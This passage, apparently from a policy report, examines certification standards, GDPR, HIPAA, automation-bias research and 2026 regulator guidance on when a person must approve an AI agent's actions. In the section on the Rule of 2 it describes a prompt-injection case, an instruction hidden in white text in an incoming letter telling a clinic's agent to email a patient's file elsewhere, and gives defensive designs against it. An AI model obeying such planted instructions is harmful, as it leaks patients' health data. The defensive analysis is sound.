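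ISO/IEC 27701's control on automated decision-making is the closest equivalent in these standards to Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not specify when a person must decide. To meet it, a bank in Berlin would have to identify Article 22, find an exception that permits its automated refusals and give applicants a way to reach a loan officer. A bank in Sydney with the same certificate might need only to describe its software in its privacy policy. The auditor can check whether each bank identified its obligations and set up a process to meet them, but does not rule, as a court would, on whether the loan officer's involvement was meaningful.

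The standard applies this control to controllers and has no equivalent for processors. A software company that runs an agent as a hospital's processor can therefore be certified for that work without having considered automated decisions. That duty falls to the hospital, as do the customer controls in a SOC 2 report.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A company must assess how its AI systems could affect people, assign responsibilities and set objectives for responsible use. It then chooses controls from an annex, such as monitoring AI systems in operation and keeping logs, and must justify any it leaves out.

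The guidance on responsible use advises companies to decide, based on their own assessment, where meaningful human oversight is needed. One option is to have reviewers check a system's outputs and give them authority to override those outputs. A company might reasonably conclude that nobody needs to check an agent that sends appointment reminders, but that a nurse should check one that changes medication lists. An auditor would look for the company's reasoning and for evidence that the nurse's review exists.

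This makes ISO/IEC 42001 more useful than a SOC 2 report for finding out whether a company has thought about human review, but a SOC 2 report is better for finding out how often the review took place. Baker Tilly notes that the AICPA has not formally incorporated ISO/IEC 42001 into SOC 2, so an auditor cannot accept the certificate alone as proof that a company meets the Trust Services Criteria.

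### HITRUST's AI assessments

HITRUST is an American organisation whose security certificates are common in health care. Its requirements are more specific than the SOC 2 criteria. An approved outside firm tests each company that applies, and HITRUST checks the results before issuing a certificate.

HITRUST offers two assessments for AI. The security assessment adds as many as 44 requirements to an ordinary HITRUST assessment and can lead to a certificate. It concentrates on attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document or harmful data slipped into a model's training set. This is valuable for an agent that reads letters from outside the hospital, but an agent that is secure against attacks can still make mistakes such as misreading a dose.

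The risk management assessment has 51 requirements and produces a report but no certificate. It draws partly on the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which advises organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight processes. A hospital interested in the nurse's role should therefore ask for this report as well as the certificate, which may include little about her work.

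### Using the reports under the GDPR and HIPAA

The GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that provide sufficient guarantees of proper data handling. A SOC 2 report or ISO certificate can help a hospital show that it chose its processor carefully, but neither proves that the processor complies with the GDPR. The GDPR's own certification follows accreditation rules for products, processes and services, not for management systems.

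The difference matters most when a patient complains. A regulator deciding whether her case was solely automated has to know what a reviewer did with her file. The auditor tested 25 of 50,000 changes, almost certainly not including hers. As in the Uber case, evidence of a general procedure would not be enough, so the hospital would need the log for her own record.

HIPAA has no official certificate, and the US health department does not accept private ones as proof of compliance. Even if a SOC 2 report also covers HIPAA's security requirements, the department can investigate and reach a different conclusion.

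Good records may reduce the penalty for a violation, however. A 2021 law requires the department, when setting a penalty, to consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. A Type 2 report could help prove that it did. Because the law concerns cybersecurity, the parts of the report about access and incident response would help most, and the nurse's approvals would probably count for little.

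## Do human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems?

Human reviewers catch some of an automated system's errors, miss others and wrongly reverse some of its correct decisions. Most oversight rules are based on the assumption that reviewers do more good than harm. Green (2021) challenged that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Newer experiments support much of his criticism, but they also suggest when review works.

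### Green's criticism

Green examined 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms, from the GDPR to manuals for court software. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others direct officials to use their own discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. He defines oversight as a person's judgement about a specific output, so his criticism does not apply to supervision of a system as a whole.

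His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. The strictest policies expect reviewers to be free to overrule the software, to understand it and to consider other relevant information. Green found discouraging evidence on all three points:

- American judges may depart from software that scores a defendant's risk, but they often use this freedom to detain people it recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
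- Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.
- People continue to defer to software after training and explicit instructions to check it.

The first finding does not clearly show error, because a judge who detains more people may accept less risk, but the difference by race is harder to justify.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that the court should have examined whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

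### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

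The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in clinical use for long. The figures therefore show that even experts can defer to software, but not how often they do so at work.

Doctors can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases, with or without access to the language model GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without access. Current models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but reviewers can still wrongly accept or reject a model's advice.

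### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether training prevents automation bias. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of instruction on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

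*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, the gap in those cases was about 29 percentage points.

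The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, and correct advice greatly increased their chance of making the right decision.

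Senior reviewers seem somewhat less prone to automation bias. In a simulation with only 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less of it among those with more training. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise found young pathologists the most vulnerable. The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several ways of presenting a model's reasoning to physicians and found that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

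Two other trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of a model's answers. They usually identified the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the model. But the 6.5% figure relies on the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

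*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations. The researchers compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who did not, and could not reliably tell the two sets apart. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. It does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, because the researchers did not deliberately introduce any.

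### Recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight outside medicine in a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers had already asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

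About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided alone tended to prefer women, while those given the generic model tended to prefer men. The fair model removed the gender difference but did not reduce bias by nationality.

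However, neither model had a strong influence. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice, rather than automation bias. The Commission's own summaries accurately describe different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair advice equally. The two groups with AI made more than 11,000 choices, and even a weak influence can change which applicants lose out over that many choices.

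The professionals saw only the information that the generic model used, so they had no independent way to find its mistakes. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said their strength was assessing an applicant's particular situation, which this experiment gave them little chance to do. They also put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

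### Checking notes that AI has written

A nurse who approves an agent's changes to patient records does much the same work as a doctor who signs a note drafted by AI. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how often such drafts contain errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into medical notes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one confirmed failure. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination, which could not have taken place.

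AI models decided which failures to count, but two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33. The total depends heavily on how strict the standard is. In a sample of the notes, the share containing a failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

The study did not test how many of these errors a doctor would correct before signing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested this on a small scale, with six physicians who used AI drafts to write discharge notes. In an audit of 50 drafts, the researchers found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The researchers also found six omissions, but physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so those details may not have been important.

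Clinicians seem to read AI-drafted notes for substance. In notes from 200 consultations, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and much less often style (7.2%). How often they make corrections varies widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that, of 141 British GPs who used AI scribes, 41% corrected nearly every document and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Neither study counted the errors that clinicians overlooked.

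Reviewers are better at removing obvious mistakes than subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined AI drafts of replies to patients. The drafts that clinicians used contained 60% fewer errors, 0.27 per draft against 0.69. But a larger share of the remaining errors concerned clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent help.

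According to the review *For the record*, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many subtle errors are omissions. A reviewer can see a misheard drug name on the page, but to notice a missing allergy they have to remember the consultation or go back to the recording.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can correct many errors and still increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses software to make 10,000 decisions, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 80 and leaves 120. If she also wrongly reverses 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 98 errors. The office now has 218 wrong decisions, 18 more than without review.

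In general:

*wrong decisions after review = N × [e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f]*

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *e* is the software's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e × d* is greater than *(1 − e) × f*.

| Software's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct decisions she reverses | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after review |
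|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 1% | 200 | 218 |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 200 | 178 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.5% | 200 | 169 |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 500 | 395 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 100 | 159 |

If the reviewer keeps reversing 1% of correct decisions, she must catch more than 49% of the errors to be useful. If she keeps catching 40% of the errors, she must reverse less than about 0.8% of correct decisions. In this example, halving her wrong reversals helps more than raising her catch rate from 40% to 60%.

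The last two rows show that a reviewer can become less useful as the software improves. At these rates, she reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. The office should therefore measure her results again after a major update. The same problem affects anyone who approves a software agent's many routine steps, most of which are correct.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. The reviewer in the first row corrects 80 errors and adds 98, but she still does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, at least a quarter more harmful than those she adds. This would be likely if she restored rent support to 80 tenants and overpaid 98 others by a few pounds. The difference in harm also helps to explain why US insurance rules require a clinician to review medical refusals but usually not approvals. If the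 clinician wrongly reverses a refusal, the insurer pays for unnecessary care, but the patient does not go without treatment.

In breast screening, human reviewers can correct AI errors more often than a radiologist's errors and still make less accurate decisions overall. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or a radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the final decision was correct were about twice as high if the opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

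Few experiments measure both of the reviewer's rates under realistic conditions. In the mammography study, 30% of the later cases contained planted errors, and in the trial in Pakistan, half of one group's cases contained errors. A reviewer who sees one error in every 50 cases may well be less alert.

### Designs that improve review

Reviewers have the best chance of improving on software when they have information that it lacks. As an exception to his general conclusion, Green cites staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screened reports of child abuse and overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A loan officer who can telephone an applicant about a missed payment has a similar advantage, which the professionals in the Commission's experiment lacked. Additional information does not guarantee better decisions, however, since judges also know things about a defendant that a risk score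 leaves out, and they do not always improve on the score.

Another option is for reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer, as the EDPS recommends where time allows. There is less evidence for this approach. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents first classified mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with AI. Some changed a classification because the AI had detected something they missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Judging first therefore reveals the software's influence but does not prevent it. Because all the residents judged the images first, the study cannot show whether doing so improved their decisions.

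A stronger version keeps the two judgements separate and adds a further review when they disagree. In the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening trial, described in the double-reading study, AI replaced one of two radiologists. This halved independent human readings without reducing cancer detection, but 38% more cases needed a further review to settle a disagreement.

Reviewers can also concentrate on uncertain cases. Suppose the benefits office's software flags 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include 150 of the 200 errors. At the same rates as before, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and adds about nine, which leaves about 149 wrong decisions instead of 218. She also reads a tenth as many files. But nobody looks for the 50 errors in the other 9,000 decisions, so the office still needs to check samples of those. This design will fail if the software is often wrong in the decisions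 it doesn't flag.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw two cues, ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated its advice on the current case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is better evidence than simply urging reviewers to be vigilant, but the trial cannot show which cue helped.

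Software can point reviewers to possible omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a program listed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions as meaningful, compared with 83 for a more conventional AI checker. A clinician using the list would still have to dismiss many false alarms.

How software searches for omissions greatly affects how many it finds. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from medical notes and asked AI checkers to find the faulty notes. The best of eight ordinary designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its warnings were almost useless. A revised checker, which listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, flagged 36.9% of the faulty notes and 6.2% of the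 complete ones. A hospital that relied on the revised checker alone would still miss most of the omissions.

### Contesting decisions and assigning responsibility

People often disagree about what counts as an error, which limits what error rates can measure. In the *OmitEHR* test, the two clinicians agreed on only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them had confirmed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where an employer and its software supplier may have different ideas of fairness. If a recruiter overrules the software, there may be no agreed standard for deciding who was right. The lack of a standard also makes automation bias hard to prove in court, where expert testimony is currently the only workable evidence.

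Review can be valuable even when it does not make decisions more accurate. A tenant who loses her rent support may want to correct her file, explain her circumstances and hear the reasons from someone who can change the decision. This is close to Min's argument about self-determination. Green accepts part of that argument. He cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and he agrees that some decisions need human judgement about an individual's situation. But he shares the concern that review on request comes late and helps only those who ask for it. Experiments with written cases cannot measure the benefits of being heard, because the people affected do not take part.

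Review should also make someone answerable for the decision. Green objects that it can shift the blame from the managers and suppliers who designed the process to front-line staff who have little control over it. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals in 1.2 seconds each. They were formally responsible for those refusals, but the company decided how the claims reached them.

Green proposes keeping responsibility with the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and then obtain public approval. The benefits office in the example, whose reviewer increases the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 218, would not meet the evidence requirement unless it could show that the errors she corrects are more harmful than those she introduces.

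## Which actions of a software agent need a person's approval?

A person usually has to approve a software agent's decision to refuse someone medical care, or payment for it, on medical grounds. For most other actions an agent takes with records, such as opening a file or correcting an address, the law requires organisations to supervise the system but not to approve each step. Data protection authorities advise organisations to also have a person approve actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

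### One request, many steps

A program that scores loan applications produces one result, and a loan officer knows where to find it. But if a receptionist asks an agent to arrange a patient's knee operation, the agent might take twenty steps, including reading old letters, updating the record and writing to the surgeon.

Small error rates add up over that many steps. In AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority calls these "compounding errors". For example, an agent retrieves incomplete data, treats them as complete and then carries out the wrong task. If every step has the same chance *p* of being right, and errors are independent of each other, then over *n* steps:

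*chance of a task without errors = pⁿ*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right, so nearly one task in five contains an error. This is a rough estimate, because an early mistake makes later ones more likely and agents sometimes correct themselves.

The step that decides the outcome may also be hard to find. Suppose the agent misreads a blurred scan and records that a patient has completed three weeks of physiotherapy instead of eight. His insurer pays for the operation only after six weeks, so it refuses. The refusal is consistent with the record, so a reviewer who reads only the record will approve it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the British regulator's January 2026 report on agents, gives a similar example: a lettings company's agent might judge a tenant from a vast number of data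 sets, and staff would struggle to trace the original error. The ICO adds that dividing a task among several specialised agents can make it harder to see where the system makes its decisions.

Agents also need broad access. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the ICO's definition, which covers AI models connected to tools such as databases, memory and computer operating systems. Some agents work through a user's account. AEPD describes tools that let an agent see the user's screen and control the cursor, so that it can do whatever the user can. For example, an agent working through a nurse's account can open every file that she can.

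### What regulators have said in 2026

Data protection authorities in Britain, Spain, France and Ireland have published views on agents this year. None of these documents creates a new duty to approve an agent's actions.

The ICO describes its January report as "early thoughts". According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the report states that it is not "guidance" or "formal regulatory expectations". The ICO plans to explain what it expects in its code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In the report, however, the ICO is firm that agents are not legal entities and that an organisation using one remains responsible for complying with data protection law, even if it tries to blame the agent for an error.

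Spain's guidance, published in February, is the most detailed. AEPD treats an agent's autonomy as a choice that the controller must justify with evidence and document. At one end, the agent proposes an action and a person carries it out. At the other, the agent acts and a person observes. Between them, the two can work together, or the agent can act after consulting a person or getting approval. AEPD advises controllers to define in advance which actions need approval, and suggests four kinds:

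- actions with a high impact, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in health care
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

These suggestions go well beyond Article 22 of the GDPR. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that whether Article 22 applies depends on a decision's effects and on meaningful human intervention, not on how autonomous the technology is. An agent that picks out events and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests does not make decisions covered by Article 22. But the AEPD warns that an agent can cause harm even when Article 22 does not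 apply, for instance by emailing personal data to the wrong person.

France's data protection authority (CNIL) and national AI council (CIANum) reached a similar conclusion in July. Their *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) calls for mandatory human validation of the most critical decisions and for an emergency stop button that the user controls.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has concentrated on what happens to the data and does not address which actions a person should approve. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, several global technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents and similar tools could reach, but have now committed not to. The regulator also sees significant risks in connecting agents to services that hold health data, and it is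 still assessing other issues with agents. In *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, Woollacott (2026) reported in September that the regulator expected more cases involving agents.

### Will privacy law govern agents first?

Min expects privacy law to govern agents because it applies to every use of personal data, not only when a system reaches the market. The timing in Europe supports this view, since the GDPR already applies to agents, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules start only in December 2027. CIANum and CNIL also point out that the AI Act has no specific rules for agents. The act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance but, as worded, probably not a private insurer's refusal to pay for one operation. The Irish commitments also show that a privacy regulator can change companies' product plans without waiting for an AI statute.

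However, the two kinds of law differ less than Min suggests, because the AI Act also imposes duties after a product's launch. Organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them and assign trained people to oversee them.

A bigger weakness is that Min compares only privacy law and AI law. In the United States, the strictest rules on an agent that refuses care come from insurance law. Consumer law applies to agents too. The law firm Ashurst reports that Britain's competition authority published a policy paper on agents and consumers and guidance for businesses on 9 March 2026. Min's view describes Europe fairly well, but an American health insurer should look first at the rules on coverage decisions.

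### Five actions on one patient's record

Suppose a health insurer and the clinic it owns use the same agent, in Boston and in Berlin. The patient with the bad knee is 70. In Boston he belongs to the insurer's Medicare Advantage plan, and in Berlin he has a private policy. The agent's vendor has a SOC 2 report that covers the agent, including processing integrity.

**The agent reads his record.** Nobody has to approve this. Under the GDPR, reading is processing but not a decision, and Article 32 requires the clinic to test its security measures regularly. HIPAA requires the clinic to limit access and review its logs, and SOC 2 auditors check how the supplier controls access. These points are settled, but how much the agent may read is a harder question. When the Boston clinic sends records to the insurer to get paid for the operation, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard applies, so the insurer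 should receive the documents about the knee but not notes about an old depression.

**It drafts a note of his appointment.** A draft has no effect until someone relies on it, so we infer that Article 22 almost certainly does not apply. Neither HIPAA nor the insurance rules require anyone to approve a draft. Rules on medical practice may require it. In Texas, for example, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates. If the agent files the note without a doctor's signature, the clinic should treat the filing as a change to the record.

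**It changes eight weeks of physiotherapy to three.** Correcting a field is not normally a significant decision, and HIPAA leaves it to system supervision. Here, though, the correction determines the refusal. A lawyer could argue that the insurer relies on the corrected field so strongly that the field is itself the decision, like the credit score in the SCHUFA case. That would be a new use of the ruling, and a court might instead treat the correction as an ordinary inaccuracy. The clinic can avoid the argument by having a person compare the change with the scanned letter, as the AEPD's advice on editing sensitive data also suggests.

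**The agent sends a referral.** HIPAA lets the clinic send the patient's records to a surgeon for treatment without his permission. The GDPR's medical-care ground can also cover this. Article 22 probably does not apply to a referral that gives the patient access to a surgeon. It might apply if the agent sends him to a pain clinic instead, because the agent would have decided against sending him to a surgeon. No authority has settled that point. Rules on medical licensing or payment may also require a clinician to order the referral.

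The law is clearest when the agent refuses to authorise a patient's operation. In Boston, a clinician must first review the refusal, and a different physician must reconsider it if the patient appeals. In Berlin, the insurer's software may refuse alone only if the patient has explicitly consented or a suitable law allows it. HIPAA does not require anyone to review the outcome.

The table gives the minimum for each action. Entries in italics are inferences, and the others follow from the rules or criteria. For SOC 2, "if listed" means "if the supplier has named the review as one of its controls".

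| Action | EU law | HIPAA | US coverage rules | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | System supervision | System supervision | Nothing | System supervision |
| Drafts a note | *System supervision* | System supervision | Nothing | System supervision; prior review if listed |
| Corrects a field | System supervision; *prior review if the correction decides the refusal* | System supervision | Nothing for the correction itself | System supervision; prior review if listed |
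| Sends a referral | *System supervision; prior review if it decides what care he can get* | System supervision | Nothing | System supervision; prior review if listed |
| Refuses authorisation | Prior review, or review on request if an exception applies | Nothing for the decision; system supervision of access to the record | Prior review, then review on request | System supervision; prior review if listed |

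The physician who reviews the refusal in Boston must consider the patient's history and clinical notes. She could read "three weeks" in the physiotherapy field and believe she had considered them. To catch the error, she needs to see the scanned letter beside the field and that an agent changed the field that morning.

### How long approval takes

An organisation that had a person approve every step would need a large staff. Suppose the agent takes 3,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each:

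*hours of review = actions × share reviewed × minutes per action ÷ 60*

Reviewing every action takes 100 hours a day, so the insurer needs 17 reviewers if each can concentrate for six hours. If it sends only the most consequential 4% to a person, one reviewer could check those 120 actions in four hours.

However, the insurer cannot simply choose 4%. If the agent proposes 200 medical refusals a day in Boston, a clinician has to review all 200, which is already nearly 7% of the actions. Two minutes per case may also be too short. If a physician needs ten minutes to read the notes for each of the 120 cases, the reviews will take 20 hours. The insurer should first list the actions that need approval, then measure how long a proper review takes, and then decide how many reviewers it needs. If it can't employ enough of them, it should give the agent fewer of these tasks.

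The other 2,880 actions still need some checking. Reviewing a daily sample of 100 would take another three hours and 20 minutes. This could show whether the agent often misreads scans, though it would miss most individual errors.

### Approval by consequence and reversibility

An organisation can decide which actions need a person's approval by considering how much harm a mistake would do and how easily staff could undo it. This approach combines the AEPD's first two kinds of action. It is a design choice, not a legal test, so an action that the law reserves for a person needs approval wherever it falls in the table.

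| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Correcting a misspelt street name: the agent acts, and staff check samples | Sending an appointment reminder: the agent acts, using fixed wording and the phone number on file |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | Changing an allergy: the agent marks the change "unconfirmed" until a nurse approves it | Refusing an operation, deleting a record or sending a full medical history to a new recipient: a person approves first |

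An action can be easy to undo in the software but not in real life. A nurse can restore a deleted record of a penicillin allergy with one click, but by then a doctor may have prescribed penicillin. The organisation should therefore ask how soon someone might rely on a change. It can also allow time to undo an action, for example by holding non-urgent referrals for an hour before sending them.

The agent should not decide which of its own actions need approval, because a model that has misread a letter may also misjudge the importance of the resulting change. The AEPD's ten rules for people who use agents, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, warn that limits written into an instruction guide the agent but do not replace permissions and confirmations. It is safer to build the limit into the record system, so that the agent cannot send a referral until a clinician approves it.

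AEPD also recommends the Rule of 2, a minimum rule borrowed from browser security. An agent should not combine handling unchecked outside content, having access to sensitive data and acting automatically unless a person supervises it. Two of these together may be acceptable. The clinic's agent does all three, since it reads incoming letters, opens health records and sends referrals. An attacker could hide an instruction in a letter, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the agent to send the patient's file to another address.

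If the clinic interpreted the rule as requiring a person to approve every action that follows an outside letter, it could again need close to 100 hours of review. It can reduce the problem by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as "weeks of physiotherapy", and can do nothing else. The second can open the record but receives only the form, not the letter. A hidden instruction to email the file would then not reach the agent that can open it. A false number could still get through, so the clinic would need to keep the nurse's check on important fields.

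### Identity, logs and a way to stop

Each agent needs its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The example needs at least two identities, one for the clinic's agent and one for the insurer's. The clinic's agent can then draft notes but not refuse payment, and the insurer's agent can read the documents submitted with a request but not browse the clinic's files. AEPD also advises giving agents credentials that expire and preventing them from passing privileges to each other, except in steps the organisation has authorised in advance.

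HIPAA already requires organisations to record and examine activity in their systems, but an ordinary access log may show only that an account opened a file. To explain what an agent did, the log entry for the physiotherapy field should contain:

- the instruction that started the task, and who gave it
- the agent's identity and the version of its model
- the document the agent relied on
- the old and new values
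- who approved the change, when, and whether that person opened the document

AEPD suggests also keeping the system's settings and the data that passed between its steps, so that staff can try to repeat a decision. Small differences, such as a delay in another program's reply, can lead an agent to handle the same case differently, so a successful test last month does not prove that the agent will behave the same way today. These logs contain a lot of health data, so the organisation has to limit access to them and decide when to delete them.

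As an organisation adds agents, people may be unable to follow them all. The ICO expects that the organisation might then need "supervisor agents" to monitor the others. These could help to spot unusual activity, but they do not count as human involvement, so a refusal that one agent proposes and another approves is still solely automated.

Staff also need to be able to stop an agent. AEPD describes "circuit breakers", which halt an agent automatically when it gets stuck in a loop or opens records in bulk. For other problems, an employee must have the authority to cut off the agent's access at any hour. The clinic should decide in advance who will handle urgent referrals while the agent is off, because otherwise staff may hesitate to stop it.

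Undoing a mistake requires restoring the old value and reviewing any decisions based on the wrong one. If a nurse changes three weeks back to eight, the refusal based on three weeks still stands. The log should let her find every later step that used the wrong number, so that the insurer can reopen the case. The law partly requires this. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must normally inform everyone it disclosed the data to. HIPAA imposes a narrower duty to pass on corrections when an organisation accepts a patient's request to amend a record.

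Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, an article for companies about the AEPD's ten rules, that "oversight after an action completes is audit, not oversight". This is true for the completed action, but staff who later find that an agent misreads scans can still prevent the same error in future actions.

### One approval for many actions

A person can reasonably approve many actions at once if one check is enough to judge them all. For example, when a surgeon's office moves, an employee can check the new address once and approve the change in 400 records, because the correct address does not depend on any patient's circumstances.

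Medical refusals need individual review because the right answer depends on the patient. If a person approves 400 refusals with one click and no review, all 400 are still solely automated decisions under EU law. A physician who signed them without opening the files would break US Medicare rules. If she has reviewed every case, it should not matter whether she signs after each one or once at the end of the day, though this is an inference because neither set of rules mentions batches. A batch approval might well pass a SOC 2 examination if the supplier's control requires only a nurse's approval.

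A standing instruction authorises actions before anyone has seen them. The ICO gives the example of a person who lets an agent make purchases up to a certain amount and requires it to ask permission above that. Similarly, a clinic could let its agent send a reminder to everyone with an appointment the next day. But if an insurer instructs its agent to refuse a knee operation to any patient who has had less than six weeks of physiotherapy, a person has approved only the rule. Nobody has considered whether a particular patient had a good reason to stop physiotherapy early, so the instruction does not count as a review of that patient's case.

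AEPD published its ten rules on 27 October 2026, and *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) led with the advice against permanent authorisations. AEPD tells users not to choose "always allow" unless they really need to and understand what it covers, and not to press "approve all" just to stop the agent from asking. AEPD wrote the rules for individuals, but a nurse with 120 requests on her screen will also be tempted to approve them all.

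At work, a standing approval should have an owner, a list of permitted actions, a limit on how many the agent may take, and an expiry date. It should also lapse when the supplier changes the model, because the person who gave it was relying on how the old model behaved.

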